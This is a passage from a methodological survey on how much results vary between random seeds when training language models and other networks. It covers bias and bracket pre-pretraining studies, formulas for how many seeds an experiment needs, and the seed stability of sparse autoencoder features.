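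In all four runs, the same kinds of token, such as word beginnings, spaces and repeated sequences, tended to occupy the same parts of the map, but the individual heads that performed tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence differed between runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the architecture and data determine the overall organisation, while chance determines which head performs which task.

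The evidence for a common organisation is promising but limited. In the main run, a single dimension accounted for 95 per cent of the variation at the end of training. It reflects whether the heads as a group promote or suppress a token. Much of the resemblance between maps could therefore come from this one tendency. Four runs are also too few to rule out exceptions. If one run in five had a different organisation, there would be a 41 per cent chance that none of the four did.

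### Whether larger models vary less

Single runs of large models would be less of a problem if variation between seeds disappeared as models grew. The best evidence that it does comes from Fehlauer and colleagues, who found that the larger Pythia models became more alike late in training. This happened even though their five seeds at 410 million parameters included one of the two outliers, which probably made those models look less alike.

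However, the Pythia models differed in training tokens per parameter as well as in size. All of them trained on the same 300 billion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter for the smallest and 730 for the largest. Every size except 410 million parameters also lost some accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000, an effect that earlier research attributes to small models reaching the limits of what they can represent. Runs of the small models may have stayed different from one another because they trained far beyond the models' capacity, in which case runs of larger models might also stay different if they trained for long enough.

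Other results from the same runs suggest the opposite. The only two outliers were both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. If two outliers fell at random among the fifty runs, both would be at that size about 4 per cent of the time, so this is suggestive but hardly conclusive. Even without the outliers, the timing of state changes varied much more among the 410-million-parameter runs than among the 160-million-parameter runs. The second transition came at step 35,000 on average in the larger models, with a standard deviation of 24,100 steps, and at step 18,000 in the smaller ones, with a standard deviation of 800. The outliers may still have affected this comparison, because the researchers included them when defining the states.

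Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that even models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, can differ by 2 to 4 per cent in benchmark accuracy because of their initial weights or the order of their training data. Such differences are large enough to explain many of the small gains that researchers attribute to new architectures at that scale. Some of the variation may be test-set noise, particularly on tasks where the models barely do better than guessing.

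*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a much smaller figure for a model of 1.6 billion parameters. Three versions had a standard deviation of 0.1 points in their average score on ten tasks. But they shared the first 90 per cent of training and differed only in the text they saw afterwards, so this figure leaves out any variation that arises earlier. Averaging also hid larger differences on single tasks, such as CSQA, a test of common sense, where scores ranged from 63.1 to 64.8 per cent.

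The 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* shows the same contrast between averages and individual tests. Its baseline average on downstream tasks varied by 0.5 points over the three seeds, less than a third of the variation on BLiMP. The researchers link the stability of their results to large training batches, which make each update less noisy. Batch size might also have contributed to Oskin's failed runs, which used batches of 16 sequences while the Pythias used 1,024, but the two recipes differ in too many other ways to tell.

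Research on image classifiers also suggests that how a network is trained can matter more than its size. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall magnitude of the initial weights, which is related to changing the seed but not the same. With a simple optimiser and a low learning rate, this changed a 9-layer network's average test accuracy by up to 26.5 points. The range fell to 4.3 points with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and to zero with a well-tuned version of the simple optimiser. A 110-layer network trained with the original settings still had a range of 20.4 points.

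The largest models in this group of studies come from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), for which researchers trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. Keeping the data order fixed probably removed little of the variation, if the pattern in smaller networks holds at this size. These ten models would allow a much better test of whether predictions, attention heads and out-of-distribution behaviour become more consistent with scale, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints were still not public.

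## Two explanations of language-model behaviour tested with three seeds

Few laboratories can afford to train a large model ten times, so three seeds is a common compromise. Whether three are enough depends on how large the effect is compared with the spread between runs, and on which stage of training is repeated with each seed. Two recent explanations of language-model behaviour, each tested with three seeds, illustrate both points.

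### Where cognitive biases come from

People prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. Psychologists call such systematic departures from rational judgement cognitive biases, and language models have them too. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether models acquire these biases in pretraining or in instruction tuning, fine-tuning that teaches them to follow instructions.

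They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to paired prompts. In a test for anchoring, the model has to choose what share of a firm's testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. In one of the two prompts, it first has to answer whether the share should exceed 74 per cent, an irrelevant number that tends to pull people's answers upwards. Each bias gets a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if the model's answers shifted as people's typically do and negative if they shifted the other way.

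The experiment used two pretrained models with published instruction data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of dialogues, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers first retrained each model on its own instruction data with three seeds, to measure how much the scores vary when only the seed changes. They then swapped the data, training OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. Models trained on the same data should have similar scores if biases come from the instruction data, whereas each model should keep its scores after the swap if biases come from pretraining.

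### How much the seed changed the scores

Itzhak and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as moderate, but it is large compared with the biases themselves. Calculated from their published scores, the standard deviation over three seeds averages about 0.10. The three-seed means are on average only about 0.09 away from zero. Four of the biases show how differently the scores can behave:

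| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 |
| Loss aversion | 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 | −0.07, −0.03, −0.16 | 0.01, −0.05, −0.02 | 0.30, 0.02, 0.19 |
| Status-quo bias | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 |

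On the framing effect, every OLMo run scored higher than every T5 run, whichever instruction data was used. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, was negative in every OLMo run and positive in every T5 run. Loss aversion scores split by instruction data instead, with every Tulu-2 run scoring higher than every Flan run. For status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, one of the three seeds in each original pairing gave a completely different result from the other two. The researchers estimate that the limited number of test cases is unlikely to produce a difference of more than about 0.09, so it is unlikely to explain the 0.7-point gap between two OLMo runs.

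The three seeds also reproduced the developers' original models only loosely. Of the 27 scores that were at least 0.1 from zero in the original models, only 12 had the same direction in most of the seeds. Some of this mismatch may arise because the researchers retrained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

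### How large the pretraining effect is

To compare the two possible sources, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which grouping of the models gave tighter clusters. They used the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette is

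(*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*),

averaged over all the models. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping explains nothing. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Pretraining wins the comparison, but 0.104 is a weak separation.

The exchange of data also allows a more direct calculation. For each bias, the variation among the twelve retrained models divides exactly into four parts. Summing each part over all 32 biases, again from the published scores, gives these shares.

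| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20% |
| Instruction data | 13% |
| Particular combination of model and data | 11% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 56% |

Differences between seeds would put about 7 per cent of the variation in each of the first three rows even if the pretrained model and the data had no effect. Subtracting this leaves 13, 6 and 4 per cent, so the pretrained model matters about twice as much as the instruction data. The seed, however, accounts for more variation than everything else combined. The paper is right to call pretraining the leading cause of biases if the only alternative is instruction data, but the pretrained model would be a poor predictor of any single model's score.

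The pretraining effect is also concentrated in a few biases: the framing effect and belief bias together account for about 41 per cent of the pretrained model's share. The researchers included belief bias because the developers' versions of OLMo and T5 had opposite scores on it, which makes a large difference between the models more likely. This choice doesn't by itself favour pretraining over instruction data, since the original models differed in both.

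### Two pretrained networks

The main experiment has twelve fine-tuning runs but only two pretrained networks. All six OLMo runs started from the same weights, so they can't show what another run of OLMo's pretraining would pass on to the fine-tuned models. The significance test shuffles the group labels of the fine-tuned models as if each model were independent evidence about pretraining, much like counting five classifiers trained on one MultiBERT as five pretraining runs.

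OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in architecture, size, training text and pretraining seed, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. The seed is a plausible explanation because changing it alone produced widely different gender-bias scores in the MultiBERTs. If cognitive biases vary in the same way, pretraining OLMo on the same text with a different seed could produce a model with different biases. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce biases by choosing pretraining data more carefully. That may be true, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of architecture, size and seed. To isolate the effect of the seed, researchers would need to pretrain each model several times with different seeds and then instruction-tune every resulting model.

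The researchers repeated the comparison on six models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B by training all the weights. Grouping by pretrained model again gave a higher silhouette score (0.096) than grouping by instruction data (0.014). This makes it less likely that LoRA produced the original result by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the models. The repeat also raises the number of pretrained networks to four, though still with one run per recipe. The statistical evidence is weak because six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation would have a one-in-ten chance of occurring at random.

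The comparison also depends on which instruction datasets the researchers chose. Tulu-2 and Flan are both general-purpose, and data written to encourage a particular bias could have a much larger effect. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that a few thousand examples of a narrow task can greatly change a model's behaviour.

### Training on brackets before text

The second explanation concerns pre-pretraining, in which researchers train a language model briefly on sequences of brackets before any ordinary text, to make pretraining more efficient. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) found that the best of their artificial languages was *k*-Shuffle Dyck, which has *k* types of bracket. Every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket later in the sequence, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. In the stricter language *k*-Dyck, pairs must nest,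 as in ( [ ] ). The model sees numbers in place of the brackets, so it learns no words at this stage.

A billion-parameter model pre-pretrained on brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the same loss as a model without pre-pretraining reached with 1.63 billion, a saving of about 33 per cent. Hu and colleagues proposed that brackets teach the network to handle hierarchical structure, which it then uses for grammar. As evidence, they showed that pre-pretraining improved smaller models' scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence ("Only Bill would ever complain") than to an ungrammatical one ("Even Bill would ever complain"). They also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, a network with only those heads did better than one with a random half of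 the heads.

The 33 per cent saving came from a single run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tested the method with three seeds on six European languages, using models of 253 to 884 million parameters. The table gives the token savings for their largest model, trained on English. A negative figure means the treated model did worse.

| Artificial language | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
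|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, 64 types | +16% | −17% | −22% |
| Nested brackets, 128 types | +18% | −19% | +21% |
| Crossing brackets, 64 types | +17% | −22% | −21% |
| Crossing brackets, 128 types | +16% | −22% | −19% |

All four treatments helped with the first seed and harmed with the second. A likely reason is that each seed's four treatments were compared with the same untreated run, which may have done poorly with the first seed and well with the second. If so, a researcher who tried four artificial languages with one seed would have seen four successes, or four failures, that mostly reflected one baseline. The measure also exaggerates small differences, because loss falls slowly late in training and a slightly lower loss can correspond to many tokens of training.

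The evidence was stronger for the smallest models. Across 48 combinations of artificial language, natural language and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), all three seeds gained in 20 and all three lost in 6. If each seed had been equally likely to gain or lose, all three would have gained in about six combinations and lost in about six. The excess of gains suggests that the method helps, though not reliably. English did best, with all three seeds gaining in seven of its eight combinations.

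### One result settled and one left open

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested both the benefit and the explanation on larger models. In the main experiments, the treated model first trained on *k*-Shuffle Dyck for 500 steps, then on 21 billion tokens of text. The untreated model started from the same random weights and trained only on the text. A third condition began with 500 steps on ordinary text, to separate the effect of the brackets from the effect of extra training. At 3 billion parameters, models in this condition scored on average only 0.2 points higher than the untreated models.

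The three-seed comparison used 3-billion-parameter models trained on a text mixture called Marin. Each new seed changed the initial weights and the order of the text, so the comparison captures variation from pretraining, which the seeds in the study of cognitive biases did not.

For each seed, the effect is the treated model's score minus the untreated model's. If the three differences have mean *d̄* and standard deviation *s*, the 95 per cent *t* interval for the average effect is

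*d̄* ± 4.30 × *s*/√3.

The multiplier would be 1.96 if the standard deviation were known. Here it is more than twice that, because three values give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

For the downstream tasks, the differences of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points have a mean of 1.83 and a standard deviation of 0.115, which gives an interval of 1.83 ± 0.29. For BLiMP, the differences have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives an interval of 0.23 ± 1.52.

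| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of downstream tasks, points | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.5 to +2.1 |
| BLiMP, points | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −1.3 to +1.8 |
| Loss on repeated lists (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 | −0.142 to +0.076 |

The three seeds are enough to establish a downstream gain for this model and text mixture. The calculation assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which three values cannot confirm. Tests without this assumption cannot reach significance with three pairs. An occasional failure could also have been absent from these three seeds.

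The evidence that the benefit persists at 7 billion parameters is weaker, because the researchers trained only one treated and one untreated model at that size. The gains were 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points at four stages of training, but all four figures come from the same pair of runs, so a new seed might shift them all together.

The results from the same three seeds are inconclusive on grammar. The interval includes no effect, a loss of a point, and a gain about as large as the downstream one. The paper's abstract fairly reports "no consistent evidence" that a grammatical prior explains the gains, but the interval is too wide to support the title's stronger claim that the grammatical explanation is wrong.

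### Grammar or retrieval

The researchers also compared treated and untreated models across three sizes and four text mixtures, using a single seed for nearly all twelve comparisons. BLiMP scores improved in nine. They discount most of these gains as unstable because the average gain was smaller than its standard deviation over six checkpoints. But that standard deviation measures how much the difference between one pair of runs fluctuates during training, not how much it would change with new seeds. Across all twelve comparisons, BLiMP scores rose by an average of 0.74 points, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.1 to 1.5 if the comparisons are treated as a sample. This is weak evidence of a small improvement in grammar, although one gain of 4.1 points contributes much of the average.

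The results for particular kinds of grammar are inconclusive. On ellipsis, where a sentence omits words the reader can fill in, accuracy fell by 2.3, 1.9 and 1.3 points in the three seeds, giving an interval of −3.1 to −0.6. But BLiMP has twelve such categories. If they were independent and brackets had no effect on any of them, there would still be a 46 per cent chance that at least one interval excluded zero.

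*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* offers a different explanation, that a model learns from brackets to retrieve information from much earlier in a text, because closing a bracket requires finding the one that opened it. The researchers tested retrieval with passages that contain the same list of nouns twice, and the treated models had a lower loss in all twelve comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, all twelve would agree only about once in 2,000 times, so the improvement is probably real.

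It is less clear whether this causes the downstream gains. With the second seed, the loss on repeated lists rose slightly, but downstream scores still improved by 1.9 points. On a text mixture called OLMo3, the loss fell at all three sizes, while the downstream scores changed by +0.7, −0.5 and 0.0. The measure also averages the loss over the whole passage, so a model could improve on it by predicting ordinary text better, without retrieving anything.

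As further evidence, the researchers replaced *k*-Shuffle Dyck with three other tasks. One adds markers that show which brackets belong together. Another presents successive states of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. In the third, the model copies a list of numbers, leaving out duplicates. The table gives the effects at 3 billion parameters, averaged over the four text mixtures, with one run of each task per mixture.

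| Task before ordinary text | Downstream | BLiMP | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The cellular automaton has no nested structure but helped about as much as brackets did, which is good evidence that the benefit doesn't require a hierarchical language. However, the table doesn't support retrieval over grammar as the explanation, because the three tasks that raised downstream scores improved both BLiMP and retrieval, and the task that lowered them made both worse. Removing duplicates may have damaged training in general, which would worsen every score. A better test would repeat these tasks with several seeds and score only the second copy of each list, where retrieval can help.

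## How many seeds a retraining contrast needs

In the bracket experiment, the same three seeds were enough to establish a gain on downstream tasks but too few to settle the effect on grammar. The number of seeds a contrast needs depends on how much runs of the same condition vary, the smallest difference worth detecting, and two probabilities that the researcher chooses. The significance level, usually 5 per cent, is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. Statistical power, for which 80 per cent is a common target, is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists.

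### Scores that bunch around a mean

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of *σ* in both conditions and that the researcher trains *n* seeds in each. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). At the 5 per cent level, it is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of experiments to pass that threshold, the true difference *δ* must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

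*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives the number of seeds per condition:

*n* = 2(*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)²(*σ*/*δ*)² ≈ 15.7(*σ*/*δ*)²,

where *z*_α/2 is 1.96 and *z*_β is 0.84. A difference of one standard deviation takes 16 seeds per condition, and half a standard deviation takes 63. The formula treats *σ* as known, but researchers usually have to estimate it from the same runs. Adding *z*_α/2²/4, about one seed per condition, corrects for this and gives 17 and 64, which are also the exact answers for a *t*-test.

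| Seeds per condition | Difference detected with 80% power | Power to detect a difference of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 standard deviations | 16% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 17 | 1.0 | 81% |
| 64 | 0.5 | Over 99% |

Swapping gendered words lowered the MultiBERTs' bias scores by about one and a half standard deviations. An unpaired experiment would need about nine seeds per condition to detect a drop of that size on the same test items.

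Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With three seeds per condition, a difference has to exceed about 2.3 times the estimated standard deviation to be significant, so if the true difference is one standard deviation, the significant results will tend to exaggerate it.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new training method with four baselines and, on one noisy task, found no significant difference with five seeds. The researchers then estimated the test's power by repeatedly drawing from the five scores of each method. If the baselines' worst-case scores had been 1.5 times those of the new method, the test would have detected the difference 33 per cent of the time with five seeds, 69 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with fifteen. When they used fifteen seeds, they found a difference from every baseline, with *p* below 0.002. The power estimates are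 rough, since each rests on only five scores per method, but they explain why the five-seed test was uninformative.

### What pairing saves

In a paired design, the researcher analyses the difference within each pair of runs. If the scores of the two members have a correlation of *ρ*, the differences have a variance of *s*² = 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). The number of pairs is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)²(*s*/*δ*)² ≈ 15.7(1 − *ρ*)(*σ*/*δ*)²,

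plus about two pairs as the small-sample correction.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs to detect one standard deviation | Pairs to detect half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 |

When paired results are uncorrelated, pairing requires one extra seed because it leaves fewer independent values to estimate the spread from. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) strongly recommends pairing, but its appendix exaggerates the benefit by giving the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as *σ*_A + *σ*_B. For independent runs, the correct value is √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²).

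In the student guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) rounds the paired formula to *n* ≈ 8/(*δ*/*s*)². A caption in the guide gives nearly 80 as the number of seeds needed to detect a small effect (*δ*/*s* = 0.2), but the formula gives 200. With 80 pairs, the power would be only a little over 40 per cent.

Pairing saves seeds only if the paired runs share something that affects their scores. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves that the saving depends on the covariance between the two outcomes. The paired MultiBERTs shared a fully pretrained network, but two runs trained from scratch with the same seed share much less. They may start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, but Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests that even a tiny change can soon make them diverge.

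As with Zhao and colleagues' networks of different sizes, reusing a seed number across architectures does not really pair the runs, because the weights have different shapes. Krishnamachari warns of a similar problem in simulations, where two programs with the same random generator may use its numbers in a different order. The solution is to generate the shared random values once and give them to both programs.

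Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined two image-model training methods that happened to use the same two seed numbers. Scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.878 between methods when the seed numbers matched and 0.876 when they didn't. There is no sign that sharing seed numbers had an effect, though four runs is a small sample. A paired test is still valid in such a case, but it has slightly less power than an unpaired one.

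### Properties that a run either has or lacks

For an all-or-nothing property, the researcher compares success probabilities. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities under the two conditions and *p̄* their average. The number of seeds per condition is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]²/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For probabilities of 10 and 50 per cent, the required number is (1.27 + 0.49)²/0.16 ≈ 19.4, or 20 seeds per condition. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small counts, needs about 25. The number rises quickly as the difference between the probabilities shrinks.

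| Success probabilities | Seeds per condition |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 30% and 70% | 24 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimates how many seeds are needed to compare two network architectures on tasks in a simulated grid world. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that acquire the skill would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference would take 369. The first figure implies that the two architectures had different outcomes for only about 12 per cent of seeds. If nearly every run acquires the skill, or nearly none does, the percentage can be that low even when sharing a seed does not make the two outcomes more alike.

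With few seeds, a researcher may not notice that the outcomes are bimodal. If the success probability is *p*, all *n* runs land in the same cluster with probability *pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For three seeds and a success probability of 20 per cent, this is 0.008 + 0.512 = 0.52.

| Seeds | All in one cluster if 10% succeed | If 20% succeed | If 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 52% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 6% |
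| 10 | 35% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | Almost never |

A researcher needs 14 seeds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success if a fifth of runs succeed, and 29 if a tenth do. The bound from zero successes in the grammar experiments comes from the same calculation.

### Why three to five seeds fall short

With three seeds, as in the bracket experiment, the true standard deviation could be up to 6.3 times the estimate, even if scores follow a bell curve. The number of seeds required is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a contrast planned from three seeds could need nearly forty times as many seeds as estimated.

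Exact tests, which don't assume a bell curve, have a different limit, because the number of runs sets the smallest *p*-value they can give. With three runs in each condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, so even if every treated run beats every untreated one, the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.1. If the runs are paired instead, three differences have eight equally likely combinations of signs. All three agree in two of these, so the smallest *p*-value is 0.25. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes the same limit for its own four seeds, and even five pairs are too few to reach 0.05.

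| Seeds per condition | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Lowest exact *p*, unpaired | Lowest exact *p*, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 3.7 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

A *t*-test can give much lower *p*-values with three seeds, but only by assuming that results across seeds follow a bell curve, which is wrong when runs fall into two clusters.

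Bootstrap intervals avoid that assumption but come out too narrow. With three pairs, one resample in 27 consists entirely of the smallest difference, so the 95 per cent interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. If each difference is equally likely to fall above or below the true effect, all three fall on the same side 25 per cent of the time, so the interval misses the true effect that often instead of 5 per cent of the time. With five pairs, it misses about 15 per cent of the time if the differences are roughly bell-shaped.

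The same problem affects the Multi-Bootstrap when Sellam and colleagues use it with five seeds to compare one and two million steps of pretraining. If all five networks improve, every resample of the seeds will show an improvement, and the *p*-value can fall below 0.001. The smallest *p*-value an exact test on the five differences could give is 0.063.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, ran into these problems early. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran the same program with two sets of five seeds on a simulated running task and compared the results as if they came from two algorithms. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two spreads to differ, gave a *p*-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points. Both results wrongly indicated a difference between the algorithms.

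A single false positive is weak evidence that a test is faulty, since a valid test at the 5 per cent level produces one in about every twenty comparisons where no real difference exists. Colas and colleagues therefore measured the false-positive rate by repeatedly drawing two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm. With small groups, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10 per cent of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5 per cent. They recommend Welch's test and advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 samples. Krishnamachari sets the minimum for bootstrap intervals at about eight seeds, and suggests a practical minimum of ten for any comparison, with 30 as a comfortable number.

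### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The formulas need a value for *σ*, which usually comes from a pilot, a small set of preliminary runs. In a second example, Colas and colleagues ran two variants of an algorithm with five seeds each. The averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and the difference of 1,382 was not significant. They calculated that a test with five seeds would miss a true difference of that size 51 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for ten seeds. With ten seeds, they found a significant difference.

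Their calculation is for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. For a two-sided test, the formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1,341² + 990²)/1,382² ≈ 11.4,

or 13 seeds after the correction. They also took the difference to be detected from the pilot, which is risky because a lucky pilot exaggerates it and makes the main experiment too small. It is better to choose the smallest difference that would matter and use the pilot only for the spread.

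A small pilot tends to underestimate even the spread between seeds. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an experiment needs 17 seeds per condition, but a five-seed pilot could plausibly underestimate the standard deviation by 40 per cent, and the formula would then give seven. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula gives.

Knopov and Shvai tested whether a small pilot, which takes less compute, can set the number of runs for the main experiment. They used 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in the seed. Most had similar accuracy, but a minority were much worse. In simulations with pilots of five runs per condition, the main experiments had a target power of 80 per cent but achieved only 60 to 66 per cent. Two-thirds of the pilots led to main experiments with too few runs, partly because small pilots often miss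 the worst seeds. Even a pilot of ten runs has a 60 per cent chance of including none of the worst 5 per cent.

They then replaced the pilot's variance with an upper confidence bound, which for two groups of five is about 1.7 times the variance. Power rose to between 78 and 80 per cent, and the average total number of runs rose from 34 to 50 in one setting and from 77 to 121 in the other. The final test did not include the pilot runs.

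Knopov and Shvai were mainly interested in showing that two methods perform equally well, which matters for any claim that an ingredient makes no difference. A non-significant result does not support such a claim, since it may only mean that there were too few seeds. The researcher has to set a margin in advance and show that the interval for the difference lies inside it. If the true difference is zero, 80 per cent power requires

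*n* = 2(1.645 + 1.28)²(*σ*/margin)² ≈ 17(*σ*/margin)²

seeds per condition, before any small-sample correction. In an earlier study, Knopov had compared two training methods with two runs each. The score measured how well a model separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, the standard deviation was 0.0080 and the margin was 0.01. Two runs per method had about a 3 per cent chance of establishing equivalence even if the methods were identical, and 12 would have been needed. If the true difference was the 0.0056 that the study observed, the number rises to about 42.

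### More test questions are not more seeds

Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and calculates a tiny standard error from *n* = 1,000,000. All the packets share one seed and one set of conditions, so *n* is 1 for a claim about other runs. Counting related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication.

A longer test reduces the variance due to the choice of test questions but not the variance due to the training seed. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with a large seed effect, 95 per cent intervals computed by resampling only the test questions contained the true difference between training methods about 53 per cent of the time. Averaging over more runs didn't improve this coverage, because the intervals became narrower but still left out the variance due to the seed.

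Longer tests are still useful for comparing particular networks. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training language models with reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) mentions a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

*Memory or a Clock?* separates variation between seeds from evaluation noise. Detecting a 5-point difference in the success rate of trained agents would take 43 seeds with one evaluation of each run and 36 with three. If evaluation noise falls in proportion to the number of evaluations, the required number of seeds is *S* + *E*/*r*, where *r* is the number of evaluations per run. The two figures give *E* = 10.5 and *S* = 32.5, so a researcher would need about 33 seeds even with unlimited evaluations. For claims about maps outside the test set, however, the paper recommends more maps, for the same reason that the MultiBERTs needed more occupations.

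Checkpoints of one run are not independent either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) defines its unit of replication as a training run from one initialization seed. It treats all checkpoints of a run, and any further training from them, as repeated measurements of that run.

### Seeds in the analysis

The tools researchers use to examine a network often depend on random seeds of their own. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network trained on the internal activity of another network. It learns a long list of features, which are directions in that activity, and describes the activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic.

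Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared across seeds. A researcher might retrain a language model without some of its data, train one such autoencoder on each version, and find that 70 per cent of the features have disappeared. Two autoencoders trained on the same unchanged model with different seeds could differ just as much.

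The amount of variation depends on the tool's settings. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. They retrained it with five seeds and matched features one to one between every two versions, counting a match only if the cosine similarity of the two directions exceeded 0.7. On average, 93.3 per cent of the features matched.

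Some features in large autoencoders are also more dependable than others. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that larger autoencoders recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. In two models that represent text as numbers, about 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders of size 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. This measures agreement across sizes, so it doesn't contradict the 30 per cent figure for seeds.

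*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features often covered a part of the activity that recurred across autoencoders, although each autoencoder divided it into different features. A retraining contrast based on features should therefore either use only features that reappear when the researcher retrains the autoencoder on the same network, or compare whole groups of features.

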